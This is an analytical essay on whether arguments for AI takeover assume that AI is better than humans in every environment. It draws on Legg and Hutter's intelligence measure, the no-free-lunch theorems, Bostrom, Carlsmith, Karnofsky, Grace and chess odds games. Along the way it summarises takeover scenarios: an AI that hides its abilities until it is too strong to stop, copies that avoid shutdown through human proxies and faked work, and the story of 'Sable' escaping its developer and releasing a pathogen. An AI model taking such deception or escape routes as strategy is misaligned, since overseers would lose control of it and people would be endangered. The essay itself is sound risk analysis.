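# Environment-relative advantage in arguments about AI takeover

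## Takeover, environments and three meanings of "superior"

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. It could happen suddenly, like a coup, or gradually, as people hand over decisions they cannot later take back. People who worry about it usually assume that AI systems will become more intelligent than humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

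The argument from superintelligence to world domination also depends on a premise about how much advantage greater intelligence gives. That advantage is clearly larger in some settings than in others. For example, a trader who beats every rival on the stock exchange may not survive a week in a jungle. "Environment" here means a setting with its own rules, resources, opponents and speed of feedback, such as a computer network, a jungle or a court of law. An advantage is environment-relative if its size or direction changes from one environment to another.

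In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said that an AI system that might prefer to be in control would weigh how much it stands to gain, how good its alternatives are, and how likely a particular path to takeover is to succeed. That likelihood depends on the environments the path involves, and the system's skill in any others makes no difference.

### Three claims and an example

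"AI will be superior to humans" can mean at least three things. General superiority means being better than a rival in every environment that matters to the contest. Average superiority means being better on a weighted average of environments, while possibly being worse in some. Superiority in a decisive environment means being better in one where winning is enough to settle the whole contest.

Take two systems, A and B, with invented scores out of 100.

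| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Computer network | 90 | 60 |
| Financial market | 80 | 60 |
| Court of law | 20 | 50 |
| Average with equal weights | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| Average with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 46 | 54 |

With equal weights, A leads by 63.3 to 56.7. If the court matters three times as much as the network or the market, the weights become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A's average drops to 18 + 16 + 12 = 46 and B's to 12 + 12 + 30 = 54, so B now leads, although neither system's abilities have changed. If the network and the market split the remaining weight evenly, the two systems tie when the court carries 5/11 of the total weight, a little over 45%.

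Neither system is generally superior, and improvement need not change that. Perfect scores in the network and the market would raise A's equal-weight average to 73.3, but its court score would still be 20. B would win if the court were decisive, despite its lower average, while A would win if the network were decisive, regardless of its court score.

General superiority is the most demanding of these claims and also the easiest to argue from. A system that leads in every environment leads under any choice of weights. The converse also holds, because all the weight could be put on any one environment. Establishing general superiority therefore removes the need to defend a weighting, which an argument from an average requires. A claim about a decisive environment needs no average, but it needs evidence that the environment is decisive, meaning that the loser cannot undo the result from another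 environment.

A high score in a harmless-looking environment can still matter a great deal because of conversion, which means turning success in one environment into resources or power in another. For example, A might spend its trading profits on good lawyers.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007) made the best-known attempt to measure performance across environments with a single number. In *Universal Intelligence*, they gathered definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and formalized that phrase mathematically.

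In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment produces an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and wins the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess. Almost any game, test or task can be described this way.

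The measure itself is a sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for all μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
- E is the set of all environments whose rule a computer could in principle calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
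- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ(π) (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Some environments must count more than others, because E is infinite and equal weights over an infinite set cannot sum to one. Legg and Hutter chose weights that reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these four numbers but gives 58 next, which is a wrong answer on intelligence tests.

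The result measures average superiority under particular weights, so a higher total does not imply a higher score in every environment. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight. An agent could lose a 20-bit environment by the widest possible margin, 0 against 1, and make up for it with a lead of 0.001 in a 10-bit environment.

Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with a crude learner. Deep Blue has a very high V in chess and a low one nearly everywhere else. The learner keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards. 90% of the time it repeats the action that has brought the most reward, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose every game of chess, but it has the higher total because it picks up simple regularities in a vast number of environments where Deep Blue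 is useless.

Even an agent with the highest possible total can fail in some environments. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Answering "yes" wins the note and "no" loses it. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player has learned to say "yes", but in this game a thirteenth "yes" gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows. That choice can still fail, which is a problem in a contest that happens only once.

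Some of their comparisons come closer to general superiority. A crude learner with a longer memory, whose table covers the last two steps, can exploit everything the original could. It can also exploit patterns the original misses, such as an environment that rewards the agent only for doing something different from last time. But a bigger table takes longer to fill, so the shorter memory may do better in a brief game. The example still indicates that a higher total should come with higher scores nearly everywhere when the stronger agent has all the weaker one's abilities and more. Whether AI systems have all human abilities and more is an empirical question. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper of February 2026, rejects the "linear model" on which all minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent. According to the paper, even highly capable systems will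 sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and a brilliant result on one kind of task does not justify assuming broad ability.

The weights depend on the choice of reference computer, and Legg and Hutter concede that changing it can change the ranking of two agents, although they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines. The total also can't be calculated exactly, because K is uncomputable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, so building a practical test from it is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It welcomes the link between intelligence and decision-making in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, without which the weights are simply a choice.

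Legg and Hutter's simplicity weights are a poor choice for studying takeover, even if they suit other purposes. A national legal system or an electricity grid would take a very long program to describe, so the measure gives it almost no weight, but control of the grid could matter more than success in a million toy environments. Legg and Hutter are not even sure how well humans would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from human sense organs, and they wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might score not far below a person. This suggests that a species can dominate a planet without an outstanding Υ.

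### The no-free-lunch theorems

Some writers go further and argue that the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, make general superiority impossible for any system. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved the first of them. He and William Macready later proved a version for search problems, in which an algorithm looks for the best value of an unknown function by trying one point after another.

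The core result is that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem counted equally. Suppose a sequence of ones and zeros begins 1, 1, 1, and two predictors have to name the fourth digit. One predicts that it will be the same as the last digit, and the other predicts that it will change. Only two sequences fit what they have seen, 1111 and 1110. If both count equally, each predictor is right once and wrong once, and no analysis of the first three digits could improve on that. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) explains more generally that an algorithm that does particularly well on one set of problems must do correspondingly badly on all the rest. Even a method that looks for the lowest point of a landscape by trying to walk downhill does no better, averaged over all landscapes, than one that tries to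 walk uphill, because its wins and losses against that method balance once they are weighted by size.

If this held for the environments people live in, it would be reassuring, because every AI advantage would be offset by an equal weakness and humans would always keep an advantage in some areas.

It does not hold there, because it depends on counting each problem the same. Wolpert insists that the theorems do not recommend that assumption, which he uses only as a tool. His underlying result is that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the probability distribution of the problems it meets. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that the theorems hold for a finite set of equally likely functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling which input goes with which value always yields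 another member of the set. Problems of practical interest are unlikely to satisfy this condition. For example, shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps produces something that no longer resembles a mountain range. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorems fail except in a few extreme cases.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues from experiments that real problems share a bias towards simplicity, that neural networks share it too, and that this common structure "nullifies" the limits set by the no-free-lunch theorems. Random data almost never compress. Fewer than one random string of bits in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. But the researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of ordinary image and tabular datasets far below their raw length.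 They also took tables about matters such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them into the shape of images, and fed them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks generalised well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their error, even though the data had no spatial structure.

Legg and Hutter had already given a short version of this reply, since their weights are not uniform. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a longer one to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had cited the theorems to argue that general intelligence does not exist. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky points out that human brains outperform those of other primates in an extremely broad set of environments, including many for which natural selection never prepared them. People can function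 on the Moon because it resembles the Earth deeply enough that they can still learn from experience. They would do badly in a universe where the future bore no compact relation to the past, but no one has to compete in such a universe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom MIRI quotes, thought that citing the theorem to establish anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

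Wolpert also cautions, however, that showing the real world is non-uniform does not establish which algorithm wins in it. Shared structure makes broad superiority possible, but finding out which algorithm has it requires examining the environments. The theorems also allow one algorithm to beat another by a wide margin on a few problems, while the other never wins by that much but makes up the difference with many small wins. So even if the theorems applied in full, equal averages would not protect against losing in the one environment that matters.

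A more practical argument for specialisation still stands. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, call universal generality a myth. They call Legg and Hutter's definition "not feasible" because, they argue, no system with finite resources can be strong in every computable environment. Finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each one. They see humans as specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is in their view good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that beats him. They expect a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry to fold proteins less well than a dedicated system, unless it contains something like that dedicated system.

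Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper, had made the same case on a podcast in December 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but accused LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence. He argued that brains and large AI models can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that the remarkable thing about chess is that creatures evolved for hunting and gathering invented it. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that under real limits of time, memory and attention, humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

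In a contest over control, LeCun's side has the stronger argument about time, because abilities a system could eventually learn don't help it if the contest ends first. But the argument from finite resources compares a generalist and a specialist on the same budget, and AI systems and humans need not have the same budget. A machine with far more computing power than people have could do worse at each task than if it had specialized in that task, yet still outperform people at all of them. Limited resources give a system an uneven capability profile, meaning that it is better at some kinds of task than others, but even its weakest abilities could be above the human level.

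### Intelligence and power

These scores all compare abilities and leave out what each side starts with. In the example, B might own the courthouse. Patel (2026) based an objection on this omission in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, from May 2026. He had told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The person replied that, by that definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the point and added that the definition, because it treats power as intelligence, would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

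A narrower definition of intelligence, such as skill with abstract concepts, has a weaker connection with power, because the most powerful people are not the most skilled in this way. Patel says, "The physicists are not running the world." He thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead people because their designers isolate strategic reasoning and reward it. Power in the real world comes more from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate. Patel claims that the way AI systems are now getting smarter, through training on economically valuable tasks such as coding, has no strong correlation with power. He does not deny that an AI could seek power, or that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives.

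Patel is more impressed by what intelligence does for groups. Citing the economist Garett Jones, he notes that individual IQ correlates only modestly with individual income, while national IQ correlates strongly with national outcomes (though some of that correlation may come from prosperity raising test scores). Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire. So Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

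The Stalin example does not undermine Legg and Hutter's formula. V compares agents that enter the same environment from the same starting point, and the total runs over a huge range of environments, so the office one man held in one country adds nothing to it. Legg and Hutter had noticed a similar problem in animal research, where bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if the test were survival or number of offspring. The example is harder to answer in takeover arguments, because a contest for control starts from what each side actually holds, and at the outset humans hold the legal authority, the armies and most of one another's trust.

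Some readers of the essay objected. One asked whether Trump would be better at achieving his goals with ten more IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. On this view, other traits matter too, but that does not mean intelligence has little effect. The objection has some force. It is also supported by a statistical point, which is that correlations among living humans come from a narrow range of ability and are a poor guide to the effects of a much larger gap.

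A longer reply to Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum discusses the division of labour behind his examples. A great physicist may be an idiot about social matters, and a politician with enormous authority may have no idea how to use it to exploit physics and technology. Human societies have to bring such people together, and power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the rest. An AI trained on the right data could in principle combine the physicist's understanding with the politician's social sense, and run as thousands of cooperating copies pursuing the same goals. Another reader argued that humans on the savannah are weak alone but not in large groups, and that a single AI is already something like a group because it can copy itself and pass on its memories.

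In the worked example, the forum reply means that A's 20 in court will rise. If the right training lifts it past 50, A becomes generally superior and Patel's distinction matters much less. Copying alone would not do this, because a thousand copies of a system that judges people badly will all judge them badly, probably in the same way. Having many copies helps with tasks such as talking to every voter individually, but helps much less when the result depends on one judge who has no reason to trust any of them. The reply therefore depends mainly on social skill, and researchers can measure whether AI systems have it.

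Patel's own alternative could also end with AI systems in control. If automated firms outcompete everyone else, and people later find that they can no longer overrule those firms, AI systems will have gained control gradually, through environments in which trust and authority could be bought.

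## What takeover arguments assume about intelligence

Patel's automated firms would gain control without any one of them outthinking the world. Other writers start from different advantages, and they often leave out part of the path from the advantage to control. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers, and found that 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. The opposing speakers disagreed about forecasts and causes, but rarely about current facts. Across all topics, speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated. The claim that more intelligence brings more power is also causal, so its unstated parts deserve attention.

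### From one skill to the rest

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers": improving AI systems, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. A system has a superpower if it excels at the corresponding task. A full superintelligence would have all six, but Bostrom's takeover story needs only one at the start. Researchers build an AI that eventually becomes better at AI design than they are. It uses that skill to improve itself and acquires the other five superpowers. It then hides its abilities while it gathers resources, and acts openly once it is too strong for anyone to stop.

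Bostrom's system therefore has to begin with a lead only in AI research, and it converts that lead into its later advantages. The last stage also requires an environment in which an advantage is decisive. Bostrom leaves the choice of that environment fairly open, though new weapons are the obvious candidate.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how other writers apply this reasoning to countries and companies. According to what the paper calls the dominance doctrine, AI systems that can do AI research will give their owner a lead that competitors cannot close. The owner would then use that lead to develop weapons such as drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Proponents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the pace and power of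 AI but expect the AI to escape its owner's control.

The value of a lead in AI research depends on whether progress speeds up. Suppose two developers improve along the same curve, with one three months behind the other. If capability doubles every twelve months on some suitable scale, the leader is always ahead by a factor of 2^(3/12), or about 1.2. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lead becomes a factor of 2^3, or 8. Proponents of the dominance doctrine expect this kind of acceleration. They also have to assume that the laggard can't catch up by copying. Yann LeCun, by contrast, argued on the podcast that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage, according to the summary by Koçak and colleagues.

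### Arguments that need less

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over humans would achieve.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
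3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and very damaging ways, for example by causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

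Carlsmith defines "advanced capability" as outperforming the best humans on "some set of tasks" that bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The definition doesn't require general superiority, so a system that did badly in court could easily qualify.

The size of the advantage matters most in premise 5. Carlsmith originally gave that premise a probability of 40%, so he thought it more likely than not that humans would keep control even after a trillion dollars of damage. His six probabilities multiplied to about 5%, and he raised this overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. If premise 5 had been certain, the original total would have been about 13%. Premise 5 also doesn't require one system to win, because many systems could each take a little power and the losses could add up.

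Carlsmith's premises draw on a more demanding general picture, in which building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". He admits that this picture may require AI to automate human abilities more fully than "advanced capability" implies. He also grants that intelligence has many dimensions, but replies that houses do too, and a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. The analogy works because a mansion is better than a shack in nearly every way a buyer cares about. An AI system with uneven capabilities is more like a mansion without plumbing, and whether a buyer would prefer that to a shack depends on how much they care about plumbing.

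Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues for the possibility of AI takeover without assuming that any single AI is more capable than a person. Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, about as well. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra for a system built around 2036, he calculates that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it, until there were billions.

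The estimate could be wrong by a lot without changing the argument much. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power as he assumes, there would still be tens of millions of them.

An obvious weakness of Karnofsky's copies is that humans could switch off their servers. He suggests the copies could avoid this by persuading or paying people to rent property for them, or by faking normal work on a company's machines while doing something else. Once some of them were safe from shutdown, they could make money, recruit more allies, design weapons and build robots. The decisive environment in this argument is physical force, because Karnofsky defines "defeat" as AIs being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes the AIs would want to do this and would coordinate with one another, and leaves the reasons for other posts.

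The argument doesn't require any copy to be better than a person at anything, but it does assume that each copy has a broad range of abilities, because all the copies would share the same blind spots.

### Arguments from being better at nearly everything

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, comes closer to assuming general superiority. They define superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and almost every kind of steering events towards a goal, wherever there is room to improve on humans. They argue that such a mind would end up with goals that conflict with human survival, and that humans would lose the resulting contest. They do not claim to know how humans would lose, but compare humanity to an amateur playing a strong chess program, who can be sure of losing without being able to predict its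 moves. They also use the conquistadors as a precedent.

The book includes an illustrative story that requires a less capable AI than the main argument does. Before becoming superintelligent, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer's computers, obtains money, finds human helpers and arranges the release of a pathogen. To do this, Sable needs a few skills and a way to turn them into power.

The main argument doesn't specify how an AI would take over, so it relies on the AI being superior in nearly every environment. If nobody knows which environment will decide the contest, we can be confident that the AI will win only if it is better in all the candidates. Someone who rejects the claim of near-universal superiority can still accept that the Sable story is possible, but no longer has the main reason for thinking that some such story is nearly inevitable.

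Commenters on an article in The Argument, an online magazine, debated a related step. One view, like that of Patel's critics, was that intelligence matters more when the gap in intelligence is large. The response was that someone can plan well and still not get their way. A large enough gap makes the better plan more likely to succeed, but only if the planner has some means of carrying it out.

The online essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that a much smaller lead would be enough to disempower humans fairly quickly, if the machine were "slightly more consistently good at pretty much everything". It illustrates this with the team video game Dota 2, supposing that every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. An average player has about 2,000 points and the best have about 14,000, a gap of eight steps of 1,500, so the odds in favor of the best players would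 be 3^8 to 1, or 6,561 to 1.

That lead is enormous, though, and the essay's argument works only if a slight one is enough. On the same scale, a 100-point lead gives odds of 3^(1/15) to 1, or about 1.08 to 1, which means winning about 52% of games. A player with that edge would win the majority of 1,000 independent games about 87% of the time, and would almost certainly win the majority of 10,000. Small advantages can therefore decide a long economic competition in which gains accumulate, but they would make little difference to a one-time coup.

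The essay also defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition. By that definition, a machine with more intelligence than all humans together would win. The remaining question is whether anyone is building such a machine, and the essay expresses doubt that today's language models are examples of one.

### Whether the charge is fair

Critics sometimes say that takeover arguments assume an AI that is better than humans at everything. The table shows what each argument needs.

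| Argument | Advantage at the start | General superiority? | Decisive environment? | Conversion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | AI research | Only as a result of self-improvement | Yes, probably military technology | Yes, from AI research to other skills and then to resources |
| Carlsmith | Some tasks that bring power | No | Not a single one, because losses can add up | Yes, from skills to lasting power |
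| Cold Takes (Karnofsky) | Numbers, with human-level skill at remote work | No, but no serious gaps either | Yes, physical force | Yes, from computing power to money, allies and weapons |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost every mental task | Very nearly | Left open | Yes, from mental skill to physical power |
| *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* | A slight edge at nearly everything | Very nearly | No | Small wins have to accumulate |

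The charge is fair to *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* and close to fair to Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument, but it misdescribes Carlsmith and Karnofsky. It fits Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but not his story, in which the AI becomes superior in general by first being superior at one thing. Far more of the arguments assume conversion. If success at research, coding or trading couldn't be turned into anything else, all of the arguments except possibly the last would fail.

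Even the modest arguments limit how weak an AI can be. An AI can take over despite being hopeless at poetry, but not if it is hopeless in an environment from which humans could undo its gains, such as the building that houses its servers. It doesn't have to be superior there, and it might hire people to do what it does badly, but it needs some way to avoid losing. This is why Karnofsky's AI copies need property that is safe from shutdown.

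### From capability to power

Several critics accept that AI systems may become very capable but question whether that would make them powerful. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary American of today. Fetching water could take Alice's whole day, whereas Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Much of Bob's power came from intelligence, but mostly that of the many people who lived between Alice's time and his. Bob also benefits from banks, the internet and other systems that help large numbers of people coordinate. By this argument, an AI as clever as one human is unlikely to get far on its own.

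Grace applies this to weapons research. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, working on it. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann therefore shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society's weapons research. She makes an exception for work that depends on the best individual. If the best mathematicians can only solve problems up to difficulty 9, all of humanity together can't solve a problem of difficulty 10, and the first AI that can is ahead of everyone.

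This is a good objection to arguments about a single isolated genius AI, but a weaker one to Karnofsky's argument, which involves several hundred million AI copies, enough to staff thousands of Manhattan Projects. In a footnote where he thanks Grace for discussion, Carlsmith similarly says that the most powerful human actors are groups, but that AI systems can form groups too. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. She thinks the outcome probably depends on the total amount of AI thinking and how much of it goes into seeking power. All AI systems together probably couldn't take over if they were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilizations.

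The rest of her case is about what AI systems would be allowed to do. Bob's power depends on being a citizen, having a job and being able to own things. An AI might have none of these, and its owner would keep what it earned. People might also prefer a less capable tool that they trust to a more capable agent whose goals they can't check. Humans' tools would be improving too, so an AI agent would have to outperform humans who use AI rather than humans alone. These points are stronger objections to an AI gradually acquiring property and office than to one using theft, fraud and human allies, which is how both Karnofsky's copies and Sable would get their resources.

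Grace also doubts that intelligence outweighs other advantages even when everyone has legal rights. By the figures she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Grace anticipates the reply, which also applies here, that living humans cover only a narrow range of ability. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random may be between 400 and 2,800 points. If those guesses are right, humans cover a substantial part of the range from random play to the best human play, at least in chess. This doesn't show how far ability can extend beyond the best human.

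She separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to gain an even larger share. The second is that whoever is more intelligent will gain control, even against someone who starts with more of it. Takeover arguments need the second claim. The first favours humans, who currently have nearly all the control.

How much intelligence can help also depends on the room for improvement, which Grace calls headroom. No machine can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe. Forks may already be 95% as good as they can be. AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than humans do, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Contests usually have more headroom, because being better than the opponent always helps. But if both sides have access to AI, as when prosecutors and defence lawyers both use it, the results may change little. A takeover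 is a contest, so lack of headroom is unlikely to protect humans by itself, though equal access to AI might.

Grace adds that the basic argument seems to prove too much. Corporations also pursue goals that differ from most people's, and they can do things no individual can, yet people do not generally expect them to take over the world. Carlsmith's footnote also contains an answer to this objection. Corporations consist of humans, so they are limited by human abilities and partly guided by human values. A company made up only of AI systems would have neither restraint.

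In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capability does not automatically become power. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Inventing a method, building a useful application and getting people to adopt it happen at different speeds, and in their view adoption in safety-critical areas lags decades behind what is technically possible. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish discusses a diagram from their essay that contrasts two causal chains. In one, greater capability leads almost automatically to greater power, so safety means keeping control of very powerful systems. In the other, people decide how much power a capable system gets, and institutions, incentives and regulation can affect that decision.

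Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI won't do much better than trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI would gain much less from strategy and manipulation, two of Bostrom's six superpowers, though it could still hack.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* criticises the inference that AI is like past technologies, and therefore normal, because its impacts arrive gradually. A technology whose impacts arrive gradually can still be unusual. dkalish expects profit and the race between the United States and China to push AI past the obstacles to adoption. The speed of adoption also depends on the least cautious users, since an AI system needs only some users to give it access to money and computers. Carlsmith's second premise already included incentives to deploy.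 If people hand over power because it is profitable, then institutions do control whether capability becomes power, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but they may still choose badly, as in gradual disempowerment scenarios.

### Chess with missing pieces

Grace's question of whether intelligence can beat a large head start is hard to test in politics but easy to test in chess, where the stronger player can give "odds" by starting without some pieces. The blogger titotal used such games in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* to measure how much extra material makes up for a huge difference in skill.

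titotal is a casual player with an estimated rating of 1,100 on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Stockfish 14, the chess program in the experiment, has an estimated rating of 3,549. The gap of 2,449 points implies odds of 10^(2449/400) to 1, or about 1.3 million to 1. titotal removed pieces from Stockfish's side on the website Lichess and played against its highest level, which had one second to calculate.

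| Stockfish starts without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Lost 1 game in 10, a win rate of about 90% |
| Two bishops | About 50%, from a few games |
| Rook | About 2%, with the first win after some 50 games |
| Knight | Lost every game |

The winning method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, and a bishop or knight 3. With an extra queen, titotal began with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. After both sides had exchanged all their bishops and knights, the count was 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. A rook was worth less than 5 points in practice because it starts in the corner and usually comes into play late, and by then Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

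titotal was responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity's position to that of an amateur facing a grandmaster. Miles said that you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. With an extra queen, titotal could. The same reasoning would have made Stockfish's victory at queen odds look obvious, and it was wrong.

However, Stockfish was a poor choice for testing how large a material deficit skill can overcome. It chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, so it doesn't set traps that only a weak player would fall into. Its developers also hadn't trained it to start without a queen. Volunteers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with a material handicap. These versions avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run them, explains in *Hikaru completes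 trilogy with Leela* (2025) that avoiding exchanges makes sense against any opponent, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4.

Kaufman's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025) cites a survey of blitz games from March and April 2025, in which each player had three minutes plus two seconds per move. To break even against Leela at queen odds, a human needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2,767 if Leela played White and 2,607 if it played Black. titotal's blitz rating on the same site is 1,200. The fast clock probably explains some of the gap, but most of it seems to come from using a program built for queen odds.

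Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, played 16 blitz games in which Leela started without a knight. He won one, drew two and lost 13. According to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), that was much better than other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games without a win. Nakamura then lost by 9.5 to 4.5 when Leela started without a rook. He drew a match in which Leela started without a queen, with even less time on the clock.

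More time helps humans a great deal. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a November 2025 match in which strong club players and masters had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played up to a dozen games at once at blitz speed. In the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five. Its results corresponded to a rating of 2,321, compared with 2,909 in blitz at the same odds against players from the world's top 50. No player beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some lost with an accuracy above 90%.

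In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes more than 400 games by masters and grandmasters at three minutes plus one second per move. Several grandmasters failed, but Jeffery Xiong, who has a world-class blitz rating, won 20 to 14. Humans needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, so even one extra second per move helped them.

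*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of many handicaps, suggests that the public games overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or try a harder handicap, while people who are losing keep going, and many humans play too fast because Leela does. Prize matches reduce these problems. A reader of the analysis who had played only about 15 normal games of chess beat Leela after around nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights, a 12-point handicap. With so few pieces left, Leela had few ways to create complications, and the reader could check each of them.

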